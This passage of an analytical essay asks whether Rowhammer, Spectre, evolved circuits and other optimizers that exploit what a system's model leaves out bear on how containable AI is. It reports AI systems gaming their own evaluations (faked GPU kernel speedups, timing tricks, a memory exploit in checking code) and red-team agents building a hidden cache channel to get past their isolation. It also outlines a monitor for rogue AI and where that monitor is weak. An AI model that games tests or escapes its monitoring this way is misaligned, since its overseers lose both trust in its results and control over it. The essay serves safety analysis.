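The second condition is the one that matters for Rowhammer. Before 2014, most programmers would have said that the rules of memory made it impossible to change a value by reading its neighbours. But they were relying on the rules of the abstraction, which differed from those governing the physical chip.

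Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* applies the idea to a game of chess played in the physical world. Besides making good moves, a player could bribe the opponent, drug them, switch the pieces while they look away, or make badly designed circuits act as a radio. Yudkowsky then replaces "almost all" with a more exact claim about superintelligence. He compares its options with those of a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, which would only report whether a statement has a proof in standard set theory. If the superintelligence's options are more complicated than that, he says, we should give at least a one-third probability to its being cognitively uncontainable. The one-third is his judgment of how unsure we should be, not a calculated figure, and he marked the page as unfinished.

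The same page also gives an example in which a physical connection is not enough to make a channel. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but Yudkowsky thinks this influence is not usefully controllable, because even an AI could not isolate any effect of the pull that it could steer.

Rowhammer and Spectre also begin with tiny effects, but an attacker can accumulate them until a bit flips or a difference in time is large enough to measure. An attacker has no comparable way to build up the pebble's pull or get a clear result from it. This suggests that it is more useful to ask whether someone can repeat an interaction, add up its effects and observe the outcome than to ask whether two things interact.

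### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which an agent uses facts we don't know to make plans that we would not recognize as good even if we saw them. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run water from a nearby river over the house's surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

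Yudkowsky gives arguments for and against expecting strong uncontainability. In favour, some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated, poorly understood and have surprised us before, and earlier generations were wrong to think they knew all the relevant laws. Against it, we understand some domains very well, and can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations, is also weak evidence that there are limits, because their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible. And no agent can be strongly uncontainable at everything, because a game of noughts and crosses on paper offers nothing to discover.

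Rowhammer and Spectre are both examples of the weaker form, in which people fail to think of an option that they could understand once somebody pointed it out. Rowhammer does not illustrate the strong form, at least for the computer industry as a whole, because the knowledge needed to recognize the attack already existed, though mostly in a different profession from the people who wrote sandboxes and operating systems. A programmer in 2010 who saw the attack program would have seen a loop that reads the same few addresses over and over, and might well have thought it pointless. A DRAM engineer would have had the background to see the danger, because the DRAM industry already tested for disturbance errors. Spectre is similar, since researchers had already published work on leaky caches and on branch prediction.

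The Arbital pages do not mention Rowhammer, but Yudkowsky brought it up in a June 2022 comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch had imagined an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AI systems had made everything formally unhackable, even allowing for "hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer that violate the logical chip invariants".

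Yudkowsky made this remark in an argument about vague plans and did not develop it. Another commenter disputed how practical such attacks are. Neither Gwern nor Yudkowsky built a detailed argument on Rowhammer itself. Both make the more general claim that a search not constrained by our descriptions of a system will find what those descriptions leave out.

### Circuits that evolved

Gwern gives a reason to expect even very simple optimizers to exploit what designers left out of their model of a system. Experts know the model so well that they find it hard to ignore. Animals and evolutionary algorithms cannot read the model, so they have to explore the system itself. They do badly at first, but they also cannot trust the model too much.

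Electronics provides good experimental evidence for this. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by changing settings in memory. The circuit was limited to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip and had no clock or external timing parts. This made the task hard, and many people thought it could not be done. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds.

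Thompson described each circuit with a string of 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then bred the next generation from the better circuits by mixing their strings and adding mutations. With 50 circuits, 5,000 generations and five seconds per test, the testing alone took about two weeks.

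No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Over the following generations, the output waveforms became, in Thompson's words, "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 the best circuit separated the tones without visible errors.

The finished circuit needed only 32 cells to do this. Thompson looked for cells he could hold at a constant value without harm, and found that some had to stay active even though no wire connected them, even indirectly, to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. A cell is a group of transistors with a continuous range of behaviour, though chip designers treat it as a logic gate that is either on or off. The evolutionary algorithm scored only the results, so it could select circuits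 that relied on behaviour the digital description leaves out.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked across the laboratory's 10 °C temperature range but made errors outside it. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population was almost perfect there. After 100 more generations, full performance was restored.

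A second experiment produced something close to Yudkowsky's radio. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The circuits consisted of ten transistors on a board with computer-controlled switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them. Scoring lasted only about two milliseconds, and the stray signals were steady enough over that time to pass. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs, though the team had supplied neither part for this purpose. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

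Other circuits relied on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that the researchers were using to observe them. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell conclude that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, because its programmer has to decide in advance which influences to include. When they simulated one of their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, it failed to oscillate. A security proof has the same limitation, since it covers only the influences its authors included.

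Both experiments support Gwern's point that a search can use physics it does not represent. They are weaker evidence about attacks. Nobody had tried to stop the circuits from using these effects, and both searches depended on partial credit. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started, which let the radios score well. An attacker who needs one exact sequence of steps may get no partial credit along the way. The evolved radios also only received a signal. To join a wireless network, a circuit would have to transmit and follow a precise protocol, which is much harder to reach by small improvements.

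### AI systems that beat their own tests

Recent AI systems have found similar gaps in the software that scores them. The best-documented cases come from attempts to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and are unrelated to operating system kernels. The task suits automatic search because speed is easy to measure.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search and seemed to make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined the programs and noticed that some of the results were bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid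 the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologized and built a stricter test. Its revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes examples of cheating programs with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *CUDA-L1*, where they trained a language model by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They timed the model's programs only on the graphics processor's main stream, or queue of work, and the model learned to write programs that moved work to additional streams. Of 250 programs, 82 did this, and the reported overall speedup was 18 times, although the computation was no faster.

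Other programs saved an answer with the memory address of its input, then returned the same answer for any new input at that address. This should have failed the correctness check, but the check accepted small differences, and a few wrong answers were close enough to pass. Users on GitHub discovered another trick, in which a program returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped.

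Li and colleagues found that instructing the model was not enough to stop the timing trick. They changed the test so the timer waited for every stream, and added a second model to inspect any program whose score jumped. With these and other fixes, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median was 1.42 times.

Test designers now expect such behaviour, but it has continued. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran an AI agent on 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the evaluation. Their test runs each program in a separate process, clears the cache between measurements and scans the code for known tricks.

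All of these were flaws in software. The timer in *CUDA-L1* left out part of the work, much as the official description of a processor leaves out time, but a few lines of code fixed it, and the flaw didn't depend on any property of the silicon. Gwern's explanation for evolved circuits doesn't easily apply here either. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code and documentation, so it can use the designers' description of the system, and streams and saved results are ordinary tools that any GPU programmer knows. Li and colleagues write that nobody can anticipate such tricks before training. That may be true of the full list, but their engineers understood each trick as soon as they saw it.

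## How much do the two attacks prove?

A pseudonymous LessWrong commenter who described a career in hardware and software systems replied at length to Yudkowsky's June 2022 remark about Rowhammer. The commenter thought that dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to fill out researchers' publication lists, and that people wrongly cite them as proof that secure computing is hopeless.

On this view, Rowhammer works only under many conditions. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and operating system, and which bit is worth flipping. The target has to run the attacker's code, leave it undisturbed for minutes or even days, and not crash when the wrong bits flip. It also can't have backup computers that check its results, or fast memory scrubbing, in which the hardware reads through memory and repairs errors. Researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times in eight years,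 but the commenter knew of nobody who had used it against a real target.

### Nobody seems to use them

That record had hardly changed by late 2026. Antipov's article that October still described Rowhammer as an attack without real incidents. No confirmed criminal use of Spectre seems to be public either, and the new variant that Kovacs reported in September 2026 came from a research group. This is not conclusive, because investigators might miss both attacks: Spectre changes nothing in the victim program, and a flipped bit looks like an ordinary memory error. But if the attacks were easy and reliable, somebody would probably have caught a criminal using one by now.

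The conditions are easier to meet than they sound on a machine that runs other people's code, such as a cloud server. A customer can choose the type of machine, test its memory for weak cells and leave a program running for days. Browsers also run code from strangers. Later attacks have relaxed some of the conditions. Phoenix took as little as 109 seconds on a desktop computer, and GPUThor worked on a graphics card with error correction turned on. The need to know the hardware still limits attackers, because an attack tuned to one kind of memory may fail on another.

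Attackers also have easier options. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws that OpenAI's model found in the Linux kernel. An intruder who can use a published software flaw has little reason to spend weeks mapping memory cells. So the lack of real hardware attacks may be due more to weak software than to strong hardware. If AI systems repair most of the ordinary bugs, hardware attacks will become relatively more attractive, and the same systems might also do some of the expert work that makes these attacks difficult.

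The commenter's case is convincing for a machine with one fixed job. Such a machine can keep its program in read-only memory, accept only short messages in a fixed format, and ignore any message without a valid cryptographic key. An attacker then can't run the loop that hammers the memory. An attack called Nethammer causes bit flips through network traffic alone, but the attacker can't choose where they occur, and the commenter pointed out that an ordinary limit on traffic would stop it.

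Important systems can also use three computers that vote on each result. Suppose an attack has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting any one of them in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million, and those two would also have to give the same wrong answer to outvote the third. Voting doesn't protect against Spectre, because if all three computers hold the same secret, an attacker needs a leak from only one of them.

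The commenter then tried to design part of Critch's imagined "immune system", a monitor that looks for rogue AI in network traffic. Many computers would inspect the traffic, and each could contact a central supervisor only through a simple separate device that sends alerts in a fixed format. A regular signal, perhaps a hundred times a second, would show that the computer was still working. People would review every alert before anyone acted on it. An attacker who took over one of these computers could forge or suppress its alerts but could not take control of the supervisor.

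The design protects the parts that have simple jobs, but inspection is its weak point. The inspecting computers have to read whatever arrives, so the commenter assumed that an attacker might compromise them. Recognizing a rogue AI is also not simple, so the monitor could miss one even without being hacked. Another participant added that the monitor would need frequent updates to keep up with new AI systems, and that each update gives an attacker another way in.

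### Only the successes get published

Another LessWrong commenter, who found this reply persuasive, raised a selection problem. Researchers gain nothing from an exploit that doesn't work, and journalists don't write about systems that nobody broke into, so we hear about Rowhammer and Spectre but not about all the abstractions that held. Nobody knows how many abstractions have been carefully examined. Two failures among four would be alarming, but two among four thousand would suggest that such failures are rare. Attacks that spy agencies or criminals keep secret are also missing from the count, which makes failures look rarer than they are.

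Selection matters less once an effect is known, because researchers can then test a batch of machines and report all the results, as Kim and colleagues did with 129 memory modules. Researchers also publish some failed attacks, such as Lipp and colleagues' attempts to run Meltdown on AMD processors. But these results measure how widespread a known flaw is, and we can learn little from them about how many unknown flaws remain. We also shouldn't count a flaw separately for each manufacturer, since manufacturers build similar products in similar ways.

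Automated testing gives somewhat better evidence because the testers choose their method before they know what it will find. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes several tools that test commercial processors without access to their designs. Each tool starts from a written model of what the processor may leak. It generates a short program and two inputs that, according to the model, an attacker should not be able to tell apart. It then runs the program with both inputs on the real chip and compares the traces they leave, for example in the cache. If the traces differ, the chip leaks something that the model doesn't include.

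One such tool, Revizor, can find Spectre and several related attacks automatically. An improved version found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. A different tool led to the discovery of a vulnerability in ARM's Cortex-A53, and tests focused on exceptions, such as the one a forbidden read raises, found three more flaws. Some selection bias remains, since a tool that finds nothing may never lead to a paper. Even so, largely automatic tests keep finding leaks in widely sold chips, which makes it hard to regard Spectre as a one-off.

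Researchers have proved that three small open processor designs, Ibex, DarkRISCV and one of the Sodor processors, leak nothing beyond what a written description allows. The methods do not yet work on complex commercial processors. The proofs for these small designs fit Dullien's result that the simpler of two password servers withstood a flipped bit. The two attacks are better evidence about complicated systems built for speed than about engineered systems in general.

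### Somebody did know

Both attacks used channels that people had already considered. DRAM makers tested for disturbance errors long before 2014, and researchers had published cache attacks long before Spectre.

Cryptographers had even put the cache into their rules for writing safe code. Before Spectre, they generally assumed that a program was safe from timing attacks if it followed three rules:

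1. It never chooses between two paths on the basis of a secret.
2. It never uses a secret to decide which memory address to access.
3. It never feeds a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its data.

Reineke treats these rules as an unwritten agreement between programmers and processor makers, and Spectre showed that modern processors violated it. The rules covered only the instructions a program officially runs, so a program could follow all three and still leak during speculation.

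The two attacks are therefore better examples of knowledge that one profession had and another needed than of completely unforeseen physics. In the same LessWrong discussion about computer security, someone described a program that leaks data from a computer with no network connection by varying the speed of its hard drive, which a nearby microphone picks up. A software specialist would see only a program using a disk oddly, and a hardware specialist would see only a microphone.

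Such knowledge does not pass easily between layers, partly because abstractions make it unnecessary for everyday work and partly because manufacturers keep details secret. Reineke writes that processor vendors do not release specifications detailed enough to guarantee security. DRAM makers did not disclose which rows were next to each other, so a programmer who wondered about neighbouring rows in 2010 would have had no easy way to check.

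It is partly reassuring that a review by a DRAM engineer and an operating-system developer might have caught Rowhammer years earlier, with no new science. But an attacker doesn't need new science either, and a language model trained on the literature of both fields might connect them more easily than a specialist in one. Defenders can use the same models, but they can act on what they find only if they are able to change the hardware or work around it.

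### Experts found them

People found Rowhammer and Spectre, and most of them had years of relevant training. To use the attacks as a precedent for AI, we also need reason to think AI systems can make such discoveries.

AI systems can find flaws in software, including software that runs close to the hardware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how researchers used an internal AI model to help find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the code that starts a machine. But that was a flaw in a program, not an effect that the official description of the hardware leaves out.

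The closest hardware case comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, an October 2026 account of tests on AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the company asked the agents to get around their isolation, and some communicated by manipulating the processor's cache. Security researchers had already shown that such a channel could carry data between virtual machines, so the agents used a known weakness to do what they had been asked to do.

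Some research groups are now also trying to automate discovery. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) presents SCAgent, a system that uses language models to look for side channels. A person specifies an event to detect and supplies documentation and a list of known channels. One part of the system proposes candidates, another checks them, and the process repeats. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to infer a processor's design from its behavior. But as of early December 2026, no AI system seems to have found a hardware flaw as fundamental as Rowhammer or Spectre.

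Still, an optimizer doesn't have to be an AI system. The improved version of Revizor, an automatic search tool, found new hardware flaws without a language model. Its developers did the hard part, which was deciding what to count as a leak and how to measure it. After that, the search worked without any understanding of the processor, as did the evolution of Thompson's circuits.

This suggests that expertise is a practical obstacle, and perhaps a temporary one. Hardware is harder to study than open-source software. An AI system can read the code of Linux, but it can't read the design of an Intel processor and would have to experiment on the chip. For timing effects, such experiments take little time and few resources, because any program running on a processor can time its own instructions.

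### Known channels can go into the model

Once engineers know about a channel, they can add it to their model of the machine and prove things about the new model. *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, by Berger and Naseredini, does this for memory. In the usual mathematical account of a program, reading a location returns its value and changes nothing else. In the paper's account, each read or write also gives a probability distribution over possible memories, because it may flip nearby bits. The rest of the programming language stays the same.

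They use this model to study physical separation, a defence that leaves unused guard rows between important rows of memory. Their main theorem is that a separated program behaves exactly as it would on perfect memory, provided that three conditions hold:

1. Each access can flip bits only within a certain distance, called the blast radius.
2. The program's own variables lie outside one another's blast radius.
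3. The program uses no memory outside this protected layout.

The second condition is necessary because a program can damage its own data. Suppose a program sets *x* to 1 and then keeps adding 1 to *y*, which is in the next row. On perfect memory *x* stays at 1, but with Rowhammer the chance that it is still 1 falls with every addition. Without the third condition, the program could cause the same damage by using an unprotected location next to *x*.

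The theorem covers the program's data, its remaining instructions and the order in which it accesses memory, after any number of steps. Berger and Naseredini proved it in the proof-checking language Lean. It holds even if every access flips every bit within reach, so it doesn't depend on how likely flips are. Unlike the calculation for PARA, it stays as reliable when newer chips need fewer row openings to cause an error.

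The theorem depends on the blast radius, which engineers have to estimate by experiment. The Half-Double attack combines accesses to rows at different distances to flip bits beyond the immediate neighbours. A layout with a single guard row might have looked safe before Half-Double. The theorem would still be true, but that memory would not meet its first condition.

Berger and Naseredini also prove that separation creates no new information leaks, though a program that openly copies a secret into public memory will still leak it. Their proof considers observers who see only the protected part of the machine, so it doesn't cover someone who watches for bit flips in unprotected rows. RAMBleed, an attack they mention, recovers secrets from the way bit flips depend on nearby data. Separation may well stop an attacker from doing this in unprotected rows, because the secret would be too far away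 to affect them, but that needs a further assumption about the physics.

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed contracts that state what a processor may reveal while it runs a program, including through speculation. Reineke illustrates the idea with a toy processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by anything else. Its contract has to list the divisor as something that may leak. Under that contract, a program can safely divide by 7 every time, but not by a secret number.

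More exactly, let O(*s*) be everything that the contract allows a program to reveal when it starts from state *s*, and let A(*s*) be everything that the attacker can actually observe. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every two starting states *s* and *t*,

O(*s*) = O(*t*) implies A(*s*) = A(*t*).

The programmer must ensure that O doesn't depend on the secret. If both sides do their part, A doesn't depend on it either, so the attacker learns nothing about the secret.

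The earlier program holds 16 public values and has a secret byte at position 1,000. One contract reveals only the path that the program officially takes and the addresses it uses. The program refuses a request for position 1,000 whether the secret is 84 or 85, so O is the same in both cases. But a speculating processor fetches entry 84 in one case and entry 85 in the other, which makes A different and breaks the contract.

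Another contract also includes the addresses used after wrong guesses, up to a limited number of steps. Now O differs as well, so the processor satisfies the contract, and the programmer is responsible for preventing the leak. Guarnieri and colleagues used such contracts to compare proposed hardware defences. They found that delaying speculative reads, or tracking the data from them, was enough to make a sandbox with ordinary checks safe. Cryptographic code still needed extra protection, because it may load a key legitimately and then leak it after a later wrong guess.

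These results apply to a simplified processor and an attacker who can observe its caches, predictors and part of the buffer that tracks unfinished instructions. For simplicity, Guarnieri and colleagues left out instructions whose duration depends on their data, so their basic contracts would miss the division example, though the framework can include it. According to Reineke in October 2026, only fairly simple processors had been proved to satisfy a contract. ARM and Intel now offer modes that make certain instructions take the same time regardless of their data, but their instruction sets still allow speculation to affect timing.

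A guarantee of this kind covers only the channels in its model. The cryptographers' three rules were in effect a contract, and it failed because it left out a channel. The newer models have similar gaps. Berger and Naseredini's programs run one step at a time and never speculate, while the contracts for speculation assume that memory keeps its contents. A real computer can have both problems at once. If a Rowhammer attack changed a program's code, a speculation contract's guarantees about the original program would not apply to the changed one.

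Some assumptions, however, cover more than the known effects. The theorem about physical separation would hold even for an undiscovered kind of disturbance, as long as memory accesses caused it and it stayed within the blast radius. Engineers would have to be right about how far the disturbance could reach, but they would not have to know its mechanism in advance.
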